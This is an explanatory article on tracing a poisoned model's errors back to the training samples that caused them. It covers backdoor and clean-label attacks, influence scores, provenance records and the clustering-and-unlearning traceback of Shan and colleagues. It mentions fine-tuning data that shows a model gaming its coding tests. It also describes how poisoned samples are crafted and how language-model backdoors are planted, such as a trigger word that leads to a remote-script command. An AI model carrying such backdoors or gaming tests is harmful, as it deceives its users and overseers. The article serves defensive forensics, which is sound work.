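# Tracing a model's misbehavior back to the poisoned training data behind it

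## What poison traceback is and what it has to show

In a data poisoning attack, someone who controls part of a machine-learning model's training data plants samples that make the trained model give a wrong output of the attacker's choosing. Poison traceback is the process of starting from an observed wrong output and trying to find the training samples that caused it.

Suppose a company trains a road-sign classifier on photographs from several vendors. One vendor's photographs include stop signs with a small yellow square on them, labeled as speed-limit signs. The classifier does well on its test pictures, none of which has a yellow square, and the company puts it to use. Later, it classifies a real stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed-limit sign. The company has the photograph, the wrong answer, the model and the full training set, and wants to know which training pictures caused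 the mistake.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted this behavior in a detector for US traffic signs. The detector misclassified 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when the square was added. On ordinary pictures it averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for a detector trained on clean data, so a routine accuracy check would not have exposed the problem. They also photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Their attacker was a contractor who ran all of the victim's training and so had more power than a data vendor, but the tampering itself consisted of altered pictures and labels.

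There are fewer cases outside the laboratory. The US standards agency NIST (2025) considers poisoning hard to mount in practice, since the attacker needs some control over training, and lists a few incidents. Users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016. Spammers sent millions of emails to mistrain Gmail's filter, and someone submitted near-copies of a ransomware family to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify that family. All of these models kept learning from new data after release, so these cases are messier than the road-sign case, where the training set is fixed and the model is finished.

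### What a poisoned sample looks like

The pictures with the yellow square are *poisoned samples*, training examples that an attacker has inserted or altered to give the model a chosen behavior. Their share of the training set is the *poisoning rate*. They leave a *backdoor* in the model, a behavior that appears when the input contains a particular signal, called the *trigger*. Here the trigger is the square, but it can also be text. In one experiment in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), a paper on tracing the behavior of language models, the trigger is the token "TY" at the start of an instruction, and it makes the model respond with altered sentiment.

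In a *dirty-label attack*, the attacker changes both the inputs and their labels. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) gives a simple example in which the attacker picks training images at random from outside class 0, puts a white square of 3×3 pixels in the bottom-right corner of each, and relabels them as class 0 before training. The experiments use poisoning rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. Dirty-label attacks risk detection because a person can spot the wrong labels, such as a speed limit label on a stop sign.

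In a *clean-label attack*, the attacker changes only the inputs, so each label still looks correct. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019) adds a faint wave pattern to training pictures of the "speed limit 50" sign and leaves the labels alone. The network learns to treat the pattern as evidence for that class. When the same pattern is added to other signs, the network classifies several of them as "speed limit 50" too, most easily those that already show a speed limit. Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples, as NIST notes, but they fit more real situations because attackers often can't control the labels. For instance, anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus signatures then determine whether it is labeled as malware.

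Both kinds of backdoor require the attacker to doctor the input again when the model is in use. A *triggerless* attack does without. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, made a classifier misread one particular, untouched photograph by adding a single correctly labeled picture to its training set. Say the photograph $t$ shows a fish and the attacker wants the model to answer "dog". The attacker takes some picture of a dog, $b$, and computes the poisoned picture

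$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x)-f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x-b\|^2 .$$

Here $f(x)$ is the vector of activations in the network's second-to-last layer for a picture $x$, and $\beta$ sets how closely the result must resemble $b$. The first term pulls the picture's activations towards the fish's. The second keeps the picture looking like a dog, so a person labels it "dog". Training then shifts the boundary between the classes until $p$ falls on the dog side, and the fish ends up there too because its activations are close to those of $p$.

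This worked in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target photograph, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.2% on average. The conditions favored the attack, though, because training adjusted only the network's last layer, which had more weights (2,048) than there were training pictures (1,801). When training adjusted every layer, the attack needed about 50 poisoned samples and succeeded up to 60% of the time.

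Poisoning can also make a model worse at everything. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) calls this indiscriminate poisoning. It shows up in ordinary accuracy figures but produces no single revealing error, so there is little for traceback to start from.

### The problem as first posed

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) named the traceback problem and proposed the first solution in *Poison Forensics*, which was published at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2022. They start from an *observed error*, a pair $(x_a, y_a)$ of an input and the wrong output the model gave for it. The task is to find the poisoned training samples that caused the error.

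The investigator is the model's owner or a third party the owner trusts. They have the model's architecture and parameters, the training procedure, all of the training data, and the exact input and output of the error. They aren't told the type of attack, what the trigger looks like, or the poisoning rate, and they may have only this one error to work from.

The attacker supplies up to half of the training data and can manipulate that data in any way, but has no access to the rest of the training pipeline, including the final parameters. The attacker may know that an investigation could follow and design the poisoned samples to hinder it. Once the model is in use, the attacker submits an input that triggers the planted behavior.

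Shan and colleagues deliberately exclude attackers who edit the model's parameters directly. They also don't try to uncover every attack on a model. If two vendors have each planted a backdoor, an investigation of the yellow square should return only the first vendor's pictures. Speed matters less for traceback than for a live alarm. A wrong output may have a cause other than poisoning, such as an ordinary error or an *evasion attack*, in which someone perturbs the input to a clean model. Ruling those out takes a separate check.

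Access to the training data is the hardest assumption to meet. A company that outsources all its training to a contractor, as in the *BadNets* scenario, lacks this access because the contractor, who is the suspect, holds the altered training set. Where access exists, the problem is much the same for other models. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* starts from a prompt that triggers a backdoor in a language model and searches 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 5% of them poisoned, for the ones responsible. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), a paper on code completion, lists further work on federated learning, in which many participants train one model together.

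### Why not catch the samples earlier?

The obvious alternative is to screen the data before anyone has seen an error. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this about as well as any method so far. It trains a classifier on the suspect data and records the classifier's internal features for every image. It then finds the closest match to each image's features that it can make by blending features from trusted images of the same class, 30 per class by default. Subtracting this blend leaves a remainder that the trusted images can't account for. A large remainder alone proves little, since an unusual but clean image has one too. But if the remainders of many images in one class lean in the same direction, and much more strongly than in other classes, *SCR* treats that class as attacked and flags the images that lie furthest along that direction.

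Across twelve attacks and three image datasets, this method flagged on average more than 99.5% of the poisoned samples and less than 2% of the clean ones. In models retrained without the flagged images, the *attack success rate* (how often the attacker's chosen inputs produce the output the attacker wants) averaged below 1%.

Even with results like these, traceback is still useful, partly because screening can only catch poison that is present when it runs. Shan and colleagues give the example of an attacker who breaks into the server after screening but before training. Each screening method also assumes something about what poison looks like. Yang and colleagues, for example, assume an attack with a single target class, which excludes attackers with several targets. NIST adds that screening generally does worse against stealthy attacks than against those that control a large share of the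 data.

More importantly, the investigator has an observed error to test against, while the screening defender does not know whether there is any poison and can only check whether a sample looks odd. The investigator can train a model without a group of training samples, feed in $x_a$ again and see whether the model still outputs the wrong answer $y_a$. If it does so as confidently as before, the group was not necessary for the error.

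Nobody can run this test on every possible group, because a training set of $n$ samples has $2^n$ subsets and testing each one would require training another network. A set of 40 samples has about a trillion subsets. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, the number of subsets has more than 15,000 digits.

Testing the samples one at a time would still take an impractical 50,000 trainings and, worse, could fail to identify the poison. At a poisoning rate of 10%, CIFAR-10 contains 5,000 poisoned images. If one is removed, the model learns the trigger just as well from the other 4,999, so each image appears harmless when tested alone. Shan and colleagues describe poisoning as a group effect, which is why their system discards whole clusters of samples at a time.

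### How much one sample counts

Still, the effect of a single training sample is the basic quantity in this field, and much of the later work is about estimating it more reliably or with less compute.

Write the training samples as $z_1, \dots, z_n$, each an input with its label. The model has parameters $\theta$, and the loss $L(z,\theta)$ measures how badly it does on sample $z$: the loss is low when the model gives that sample's label a high probability. Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ with the lowest average loss over all $n$ samples. Now remove one sample $z$ and train again, which gives slightly different parameters $\hat\theta_{-z}$. For a test case $z_{\text{test}}$, the *leave-one-out* effect of $z$ is

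$$L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta).$$

In traceback, the test case is the observed error, $z_{\text{test}} = (x_a, y_a)$, with the wrong output $y_a$ as the label. A positive number therefore means that the model would have given that output a lower probability if it had not been trained on $z$, so $z$ helped cause the error.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought in a shortcut from statistics that avoids the retraining. Suppose that $z$ gets a small extra weight $\epsilon$ in the average loss. At the old minimum the gradient of the average loss (its slope in each parameter) was zero. At the new minimum, the slope of the old average and the extra slope from $z$ have to cancel:

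$$H\,\Delta\theta + \epsilon\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta) \approx 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta\theta \approx -\epsilon\, H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is the shift in the parameters, $\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which records how steeply that loss curves in each direction. Removing $z$ altogether amounts to $\epsilon = -1/n$. Multiplying the resulting shift by the gradient of the test loss gives the change in that loss:

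$$L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The right-hand side is an *influence score*, an estimate of how much one training sample contributed to one particular output. It is large when the loss gradients of the training sample and the observed error point in similar directions. The inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$ gives extra weight to directions in which moving the parameters barely raises the loss on the other samples.

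Sign conventions differ between papers. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) uses the form given here. Koh and Liang's main formula gives the effect of adding weight to $z$, so it has the opposite sign and no $1/n$ factor.

The estimate can be rough, as a model with one parameter shows. If the parameter $\theta$ is fitted to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 with loss $\tfrac12(\theta - z)^2$, the best fit is the mean, 4. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient for the sample 10 is $4 - 10 = -6$, so the formula predicts that removing that sample changes the fit by $-6/4 = -1.5$. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true change is $-2$ and the estimate is off by 25%. With a hundred samples, it would be off by 1%.

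The derivation assumes that the loss has exactly one minimum and that the model has been trained all the way to it. Koh and Liang tested it where both conditions hold, on a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits. For the 500 training images with the largest scores on one misread digit, the predicted changes in loss closely matched those from retraining. Deep networks meet neither condition, and *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) reviews work that found discrepancies between the scores and retraining in such networks, partly because randomness in the starting point and during training also affects the result.

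The other obstacle is computation. A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by approximating the product of $H^{-1}$ with the test gradient once per observed error. Each training sample then needs only one gradient and one multiplication. Plain influence scores still do poorly on poisoned deep networks. Shan and colleagues got less than 69% precision and recall with them on a backdoor triggered by a yellow square.

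### Precision, recall and the price of a false positive

*Precision* is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned. *Recall* is the share of poisoned samples that get flagged. Suppose a training set has ten images, three of them poisoned, and a method ranks all ten from most to least suspicious, putting the poisoned ones in places 1, 2 and 5. If the investigator flags the top four, two of the four are poisoned, so precision is 50%. The flagged images include two of the three poisoned ones, so recall is 67%.

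Flagging five instead would raise recall to 100% and precision to 60%, so both numbers depend on the cutoff. *AUPRC*, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures the quality of the ranking without choosing a cutoff. A common way to compute it is to average the precision at each rank where a poisoned sample appears. Here those precisions are $1/1$, $2/2$ and $3/5$, which average to 0.87. A ranking with all the poisoned samples first scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the poisoning rate.

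None of these is the same as the false-positive rate that screening papers report, and they can differ widely from it. A screen that performs exactly at the bounds of Yang and colleagues catches 99.5% of the poison and wrongly flags 2% of the clean data. On 50,000 images with a poisoning rate of 1%, it would catch about 498 of the 500 poisoned images but also flag 990 of the 49,500 clean ones, for a precision of 33%.

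Throwing out 990 good pictures is fine for cleaning a dataset, because the company still has more than 48,000. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the cleaned models stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the accuracy that perfect removal would have given.

Traceback uses flagged samples to identify whoever supplied them. If two out of three flagged samples were clean, those two would implicate suppliers who did nothing wrong, and who may lose a contract or face a lawsuit as a result. Shan and colleagues therefore make high precision their first requirement. They also want high recall, because several parties may have planted the samples together, and a method that finds only some of the samples may find only some of the parties.

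Precision also depends on how much of the training data is poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the rate in the standard yellow-square experiments, the same screen would reach 85% precision without being any better at telling poisoned images from clean ones. A traceback method's precision is therefore hard to interpret without the poisoning rate.

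## Records to keep before anything goes wrong

The road-sign company could start an investigation because it had kept its training pictures. It could have done very little with only the model. The table lists what an investigator needs on the day of the incident.

| Record | What fails without it |
|---|---|
| The input and output of the error | Every method, since traceback starts from them |
| The exact training set, clean samples included | Any search for the responsible samples |
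| A *provenance record* for each sample: who supplied it, when, and how it has changed since | Naming a source, even after finding the right samples |
| Training code, software versions and settings | Approximate unlearning, and any check that retrains the model |
| *Checkpoints* (copies of the model's parameters from points during training), with the learning rate at each | Influence scores that follow a sample's effect through training |
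| Each participant's updates, if several parties train one model together | Telling the participants apart |

### The data as the model saw it

Records for a language model may have to go back to the text it was first trained on. 凤凰网科技's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an experiment by researchers at UC Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch and hid malicious instructions in ordinary-looking documents, such as the notes programmers attach to code changes. Whenever a file path contained the word "anthropic", the model was supposed to produce a command that runs a remote script. The researchers then used only clean data to train the models as agents that operate a command line. With 0.1% of the original training text poisoned, the largest model still produced the attacker's command on 92.7%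 of the test prompts that contained the trigger.

An investigator with only the second-stage data would be searching a clean dataset. Companies that fine-tune a downloaded model are often in this position because they never had the text it was pretrained on.

The 92.7% figure is also a reason to save the wrong output itself. The researchers tried each prompt 32 times and counted a success if any attempt contained the command. If all prompts were equally susceptible, a rate of about 8% per attempt would produce that figure, and someone who reran the prompt once after an incident would probably see nothing wrong.

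The clean training data is worth keeping along with the suspicious part, because it can strengthen the poison's effect. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found this in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*. Their poisoned samples showed a model gaming its coding tests, under a prompt that said its only goal was to pass the grading script. A model fine-tuned on these samples alone gave misaligned answers under that prompt about 7% of the time, much like the model before fine-tuning. When the researchers diluted the poisoned samples to 20% of the data with clean samples that had an ordinary prompt, the rate under the grading prompt rose to 16%. The rate under an ordinary prompt did not change.

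Their explanation is that the task and the trigger always appear together in the poisoned data, so the model can connect the bad behavior to either one, and training tends to favor the task. The clean samples show the same task without the bad behavior, which makes the trigger the better predictor. The experiments used small models and purpose-built datasets, so it is unclear how often this happens elsewhere. Where it does, an investigator who had lost the clean samples could retrain on the poisoned ones, find no backdoor and wrongly rule them out as the cause.

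A list of web addresses can't replace saved data either. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines Poison Fountain, a web feed that generates a new document with planted errors each time a program requests one. The researchers collected 2,000 documents and looked for distinctive strings to search for elsewhere. Every planted error confirmed by hand, such as an invented code symbol called JSONRPCErrorError, appeared exactly once. Only clean text recurred, such as software licenses and real names. Searching the web for the poison therefore could not work, and the researchers had to rely on records of what web crawlers had fetched. A company that trains on web pages needs to save the text it downloads, along with the address and time, because a second visit may return something else.

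### Where each sample came from

A provenance record is more useful when it identifies individual contributors as well as the company that supplied the data. Security Boulevard's *NDSS 2025* (2026) names Amazon Mechanical Turk, Appen and TELUS International as commercial providers that gather data from others. If the road-sign company bought its pictures from such a firm and recorded only the firm's name, its records would not identify the attacker, who might be one freelancer among hundreds. Recording separately who took a picture and who labeled it also helps, because in a dirty-label attack these may be different people, and the photographer may have done nothing wrong.

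Someone who can tamper with training data may be able to tamper with the records too. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) proposes a cryptographic defense that combines hashes, a Merkle tree and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes completely if even one pixel of a picture changes. To build a Merkle tree, the company hashes every sample, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, called the root, is left. It then signs the root. Changing any sample later would change the root, and nobody can produce a valid signature for the new root without the company's key.

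This takes little storage. At 32 bytes per hash, the fingerprints of 50,000 pictures take 1.6 MB. Proving that a particular picture was in the signed set takes 16 more hashes, or about 500 bytes, because 16 rounds of pairing reduce 50,000 hashes to one. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* applies the same general idea to datasets, software and models, using a specification originally meant for detecting tampering in media files.

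Signed hashes would expose the attacker in Shan and colleagues' example, who breaks into the server after screening but before training, because the root computed at the start of training would not match the one from the screening. They would not expose a vendor who poisons pictures before delivering them, since those pictures never change afterwards. In that case, the hashes would still prove that the pictures in the company's archive are the ones it signed for on delivery.

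### Settings and software

*Approximate unlearning* means adjusting a trained model so that it behaves roughly as if some samples had never been used. Shan and colleagues' traceback method depends on it. The code released with their paper, SANDLab's *Traceback of Data Poisoning Attacks in Neural Networks*, comes with a warning that anyone adapting it should use the same settings for unlearning as for the original training, including the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), the optimizer (the rule for making adjustments) and the augmentation (random changes to the pictures, such as flips and crops). If unlearning becomes unstable, the advice is to lower the learning rate or cap the size of the gradients.

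The code also specifies exact software versions and was tested on Python 3.6.8. Python 3.6 stopped receiving updates in December 2021, eight months before the paper appeared at its conference. An investigation can start years after training, so archiving the whole software environment is safer than keeping only a list of version numbers. The random seed and batch order belong in the archive too, because nobody can repeat a training run closely without them.

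### Checkpoints and what they cost

According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, a training program can support influence scores that follow training over time by saving the current parameters and learning rate at a few evenly spaced steps. The rest of training runs as usual.

Methods such as Koh and Liang's influence functions need only the final parameters and the training data, but the final parameters hold little trace of when and how strongly each sample acted on them. In a two-class classifier with the usual loss, the gradient of a sample's loss with respect to the model's raw score has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the sample's label. The gradient is 0.5 early in training, when $p$ is 50%, and 0.001 once the model has learned the sample and $p$ is 99.9%. A poisoned picture that the model learned thoroughly can therefore have a gradient 500 times smaller at the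 end than it had early in training. With early checkpoints, an investigator can recompute the larger gradients and include them in the picture's influence score.

A company that kept no checkpoints could train the model again and save checkpoints this time. That costs as much as the original training, and the second run will not match the first exactly unless the seed, batch order, software and hardware are all the same.

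Storing checkpoints takes few resources by comparison. A language model with 8 billion parameters, at 2 bytes each, takes 16 GB per checkpoint, so ten checkpoints take 160 GB. ResNet-18, a small image network, has about 11 million parameters. At 4 bytes each, one checkpoint takes about 44 MB and ten take 440 MB, roughly three times the size of the CIFAR-10 training images.

The optimizer and the fine-tuning method can change these figures a lot. The popular optimizer AdamW keeps two running averages for every parameter, which are also needed to repeat a training step exactly. At 4 bytes each, they add 64 GB per checkpoint for the 8-billion-parameter model, bringing ten checkpoints to 800 GB. Many companies reduce storage by fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. With 40 million added parameters, each checkpoint needs only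 80 MB, plus a single copy of the original model shared by all checkpoints.

Records of shared training take more space, because each participant's update can be as large as the model. Twenty participants who train the small image network for 100 rounds produce 88 GB of updates. An operator who keeps only the combined model from each round loses the individual updates.

### Tracking each sample during training

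Checkpoints are snapshots, and an investigator has to work out afterwards what each sample did in between. The alternative is to track the samples while training runs. In the simplest form of training, one step on a batch $B_t$ of $b$ samples changes the parameters by

$$\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t = -\frac{\eta_t}{b}\sum_{i \in B_t} \nabla_\theta L(z_i,\theta_t),$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. Each sample contributes one term to the sum. Training programs normally compute the sum and throw away the separate terms.

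*PoisonSpot* (Hailemariam and Eshete, 2025) tracks how individual training samples affect a model's parameter updates over time. It adapts dynamic taint tracking, a software security technique in which an analyst marks data from an untrusted source and follows the mark through each operation of a running program to learn which results depend on that data. In *PoisonSpot*, the training samples take the place of the untrusted data, and the parameter updates take the place of the results. The system uses this history, which Hailemariam and Eshete call provenance lineage, to attribute poisoning influence to individual samples, then flags the high-risk ones for rejection.

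The targets are clean-label backdoors. A sample's effect on the parameters is separate evidence that doesn't depend on the sample or its label looking odd.

*PoisonSpot* is a screening method that flags samples without needing an observed error, so an investigator would still have to test whether the flagged samples caused the error. The tracking has to run from the start of training, since nobody can add it to a finished run.

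For the small image network, one sample's term in the sum is as large as the model itself, 44 MB. Saving every term for 50,000 pictures would take 2.2 terabytes for a single pass through the data, and training usually makes many passes. A practical system of this kind has to store a summary of each effect or cover only part of the network.

### Checking that the declared data is the real data

If a contractor or an employee ran the training, the company may have only that person's word that the archived dataset is the one they used. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes Proof-of-Training-Steps, a way for an auditor to check this for language models.

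The trainer and the auditor start from the same checkpoint. The trainer performs one step and hands over the new parameters, along with the batch of data, the optimizer, the loss function, the random seed, and the hardware and software details where they matter. The auditor then repeats the step but updates only the last layer or last few layers. If the auditor's version of those layers differs from the trainer's by more than a set threshold, the auditor rejects the step. The auditor sets the threshold by doing repeated runs to measure how much results vary when the step is performed honestly.

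Repeating only the last layers makes the check practical, in one case three times faster than the training step itself. For a single step, this loses no accuracy in those layers, because the gradients for every layer are computed from the same starting parameters. Over several steps it does lose accuracy, because the trainer's early layers change while the auditor's stay frozen. In a test on a Llama model, detection got worse as the number of steps rose from one to four.

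Seddik and colleagues tested four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. In one attack, the trainer declared a clean batch but secretly used a partly poisoned one, to make the model refuse harmless instructions that contained a trigger. With 10% of the batch poisoned, rerunning the last layer alone gave a marked difference for three of the models. For the fourth, Llama-3.2-1B, the difference appeared only at 50%, even though the attack at 10% worked better on that model than on any other. Its average success rate there was 56.4%, but results varied widely between runs. Rerunning a few more layers improved detection. The check also caught trainers who added up to three extra poisoned steps before reporting.

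The method needs identical hardware on both sides and works poorly with LoRA, which doesn't adjust the layers the method compares. The evidence so far covers only the fine-tuning of small models. The check also needs pairs of checkpoints from consecutive steps, so a company can't run it later from ten evenly spaced checkpoints, which may be thousands of steps apart. An auditor can, however, pick the steps at random instead of checking all of them.

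A passed check shows that the trainer used the declared batch and settings for that step, not that the batch was clean. If the road-sign vendor's altered pictures were in the declared data, the auditor would still reproduce the step and accept it. That is the right result for traceback, because the poisoned pictures are then in the archive where the investigator will look.

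## Narrowing the training set by clustering and unlearning

Because poisoned samples work as a group, Shan and colleagues search the archived training set by elimination. Their system looks for large groups of training samples that weren't needed to produce the error, rules them out, and repeats this on the rest. It flags the samples it can't rule out.

### The test for clearing a group

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the model trained on the full training set $D$, and let $\mathcal{F}^-$ be a model trained without some group of samples $D_1$. The system clears $D_1$ if

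$$\ell(\mathcal{F}(x_a), y_a) \;\ge\; \ell(\mathcal{F}^-(x_a), y_a).$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer $y_a$. A low loss means high confidence, so a group passes if the model is at least as confident in its mistake without the group as with it. Shan and colleagues follow this formula in their experiments, but their text introducing it mistakenly reverses the condition, requiring that removal not increase the attack's confidence.

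The reasoning is that the model learns something from the poison that it doesn't learn from the clean data, so removing clean samples should leave the planted behavior intact. It may even strengthen the behavior, because poison then makes up a larger share of the remaining data.

Shan and colleagues support this with a proof for an idealized case, in which training always finds the best possible model for its data. Let $\alpha$ be the clean share of the training data before the removal and $\alpha^-$ the clean share afterwards. Let $P$ and $P^-$ be the average losses of the two models on the attacker's inputs, with the attacker's chosen answers as labels. Since each model is the best one for its own mix of data, it follows that

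$$(\alpha - \alpha^-)(P - P^-) \ge 0.$$

If the removal lowers the loss, then $P - P^-$ is positive and $\alpha^-$ can't be larger than $\alpha$, so the group contained at most its proportional share of the poison. This doesn't prove that the group was clean, but in practice Shan and colleagues found that the groups they cleared contained no poison.

If the loss stays exactly the same, the left side is zero and the inequality gives no information about the group, but the clearing rule still clears it. Such ties can occur when the poison is spread across several groups, because a model trained without one of them can still learn the trigger from the others.

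### Describing each sample by a gradient

The test works best on groups that are either all clean or full of poison. To find them, the system represents each sample as a vector showing how the weights in the network's last layer affect the loss when the model unlearns that sample, then groups similar vectors. Shan and colleagues expect this to separate the two kinds of data, because unlearning poisoned samples should move the model towards one on which the attack fails, while unlearning clean samples should move it back towards its random starting point.

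They represent forgetting with a substitute label that gives every class the same probability, as if the model had learned nothing about the sample. Suppose there are $C$ classes. Let $h$ be the sample's features (the activations that enter the last layer), $W$ the last layer's weights, $z = Wh$ the scores for the classes, and $p$ the probabilities that the model computes from those scores. With the uniform label $u = (1/C, \dots, 1/C)$, the loss is

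$$\ell = -\sum_c \tfrac{1}{C}\log p_c = -\tfrac{1}{C}\sum_c z_c + \log\sum_c e^{z_c}.$$

The slope of this loss in the score $z_c$ is $p_c - 1/C$. Each score depends on its own row of weights, and changes with them in proportion to $h$. Multiplying the two gives

$$\nabla_W\,\ell = (p-u)\,h^{\top},$$

the output probabilities minus the uniform vector, times the features. With three classes, probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and features of 2 and 1, the difference $p-u$ is (0.57, −0.28, −0.28). The gradient then has six entries: 1.13 and 0.57 for the first class, and −0.57 and −0.28 for each of the other two.

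The sample's own label appears nowhere in this formula, so the calculation is the same for dirty-label and clean-label attacks. What matters is the answer that the trained model gives and the features behind it. For two samples, the inner product of the gradients is

$$\left(p\cdot p' - \tfrac{1}{C}\right)(h\cdot h').$$

With ten classes and confident predictions, the first factor is 0.9 if the model puts both samples in the same class and −0.1 if it doesn't. In the road-sign case, the model puts a stop sign with a yellow square in the same class as ordinary speed-limit signs, so only the features distinguish them.

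The probabilities are computed from the features, so two samples with identical features always have identical gradients. The gradient can enlarge an existing difference between samples but can't create one. Shan and colleagues tested an attack called TaCT, which is designed to make poisoned and clean samples overlap in the network's activations, and found that the gradients still separated them. They think this is because gradients measure a sample's effect on the parameters. By the formula above, though, the samples' features must still have differed.

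For large models, the system keeps only a random 1% of the last layer's weights. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, varying this share from 0.1% to 5% barely changed precision or recall.

### Splitting, unlearning and repeating

The system next sorts the vectors into two clusters with k-means. This algorithm starts from two center points, assigns each vector to the nearer one, moves each center to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the centers stop moving. The system uses a version that works on small batches, so several machines can split the work.

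Testing a cluster $D_1$ requires a model that has not learned from it. Training one from scratch would be expensive, and random differences between training runs would blur the comparison. Methods that unlearn personal data for privacy reasons can offer provable guarantees, but they are slow and get worse as the number of samples grows, and a cluster can hold half the training set. Shan and colleagues instead continue training the finished model, with the original settings, to minimize

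$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D_1}\ell(\mathcal{F}(x), u) \;+ \sum_{(x,y)\in D\setminus D_1}\ell(\mathcal{F}(x), y).$$

The first sum pushes the model towards a uniform answer on the cluster, and the second keeps its answers on all other samples consistent with their labels.

If the loss on the observed error has not risen, the system clears the cluster and splits the remaining samples again. Cleared samples stay in the second sum in later rounds, so each test still compares against the full training set. When the system can't clear either cluster, it stops and flags all the remaining samples. If this happens in the first round, Shan and colleagues conclude that the error did not come from poisoning.

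In the yellow-square backdoor on CIFAR-10, 5,000 of the 50,000 training images are poisoned. Before any unlearning, the average loss on the observed errors is 0.09, which corresponds to a 91% probability for the wrong answer. Suppose the first split puts 27,000 clean images in one cluster and the other 18,000 clean images in the second, along with all 5,000 poisoned images.

- Unlearning an innocent cluster lowers the loss to 0.02, or a probability of 98%. The system clears the 27,000 images and splits the remaining 23,000.
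- Unlearning a poisoned cluster raises the loss to 6.91, or a probability of 0.1%. The system keeps that cluster under suspicion.

The cluster sizes are invented, but the losses are the averages that Shan and colleagues measured. The search took 3.2 rounds on average.

The jump to 6.91 is larger than the unlearning objective requires. A model that met the objective exactly would give each of the ten classes a probability of 10%, for a loss of 2.30 on the wrong answer. At 6.91, the model has switched firmly to another answer, presumably the correct one.

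The losses are just as easy to tell apart for Bullseye Polytope, a clean-label attack that needs no trigger. Its poisoned pictures surround one chosen target picture in the network's feature space, so the model gives the target their label. The loss starts at 0.61. Unlearning an innocent cluster lowers it to 0.39, while unlearning a poisoned one raises it to 8.81. But the search on CIFAR-10 took 10.7 rounds.

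Shan and colleagues attribute the extra rounds to the poisoned samples lying closer to the clean ones. The amount of poison may matter as much. If every round ruled out half of the remaining samples, narrowing 50,000 images to the 5,000 poisoned in the yellow-square attack would take 3.3 rounds. Narrowing them to the five images poisoned in the Bullseye Polytope attack, 0.01% of the training set, would take 13.3.

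### Precision, recall and runtime

The dirty-label tests cover three attacks. *BadNets* is the yellow-square attack. *Trojan* uses a trigger that the attacker optimized against the network, and is tested on a model that recognizes 2,622 faces. The *physical backdoor* uses real eyeglasses as the trigger, in photographs of ten people. The figures in the two tables below are averages over 1,000 observed errors.

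| Dirty-label attack and dataset | Training samples | Poisoning rate | Precision | Recall | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11.2 |
| BadNets, ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 10% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 142.5 |
| Trojan, VGGFace | 2,622,000 | 10% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 208.9 |
| Physical backdoor, Wenger Face | 762 | 10% | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2.1 |

In the first row, the system finds about 4,945 of the 5,000 poisoned images and wrongly flags about 25 of the 45,000 clean ones. The 1,000 errors behind each row come from ten versions of the attack, with 100 errors each, so they are less varied than one might expect. Small differences between rows also mean little, since a separate test of BadNets on ImageNet, with the same 1% of last-layer weights, gave a recall of 97.9% instead of 99.1%.

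The clean-label tests include two attacks besides Bullseye Polytope. *Witches' Brew*, like Bullseye Polytope, targets one unaltered picture, but it works on models trained from scratch. It makes small changes to the poisoned pictures so that their gradients line up with the gradient that would produce the error. The *malware backdoor* plants a pattern of 128 file features that makes a classifier label malicious software as harmless.

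| Clean-label attack and dataset | Training samples | Poisoning rate | Precision | Recall | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullseye Polytope, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.01% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19.2 |
| Bullseye Polytope, ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 0.01% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 202.0 |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1% | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21.4 |
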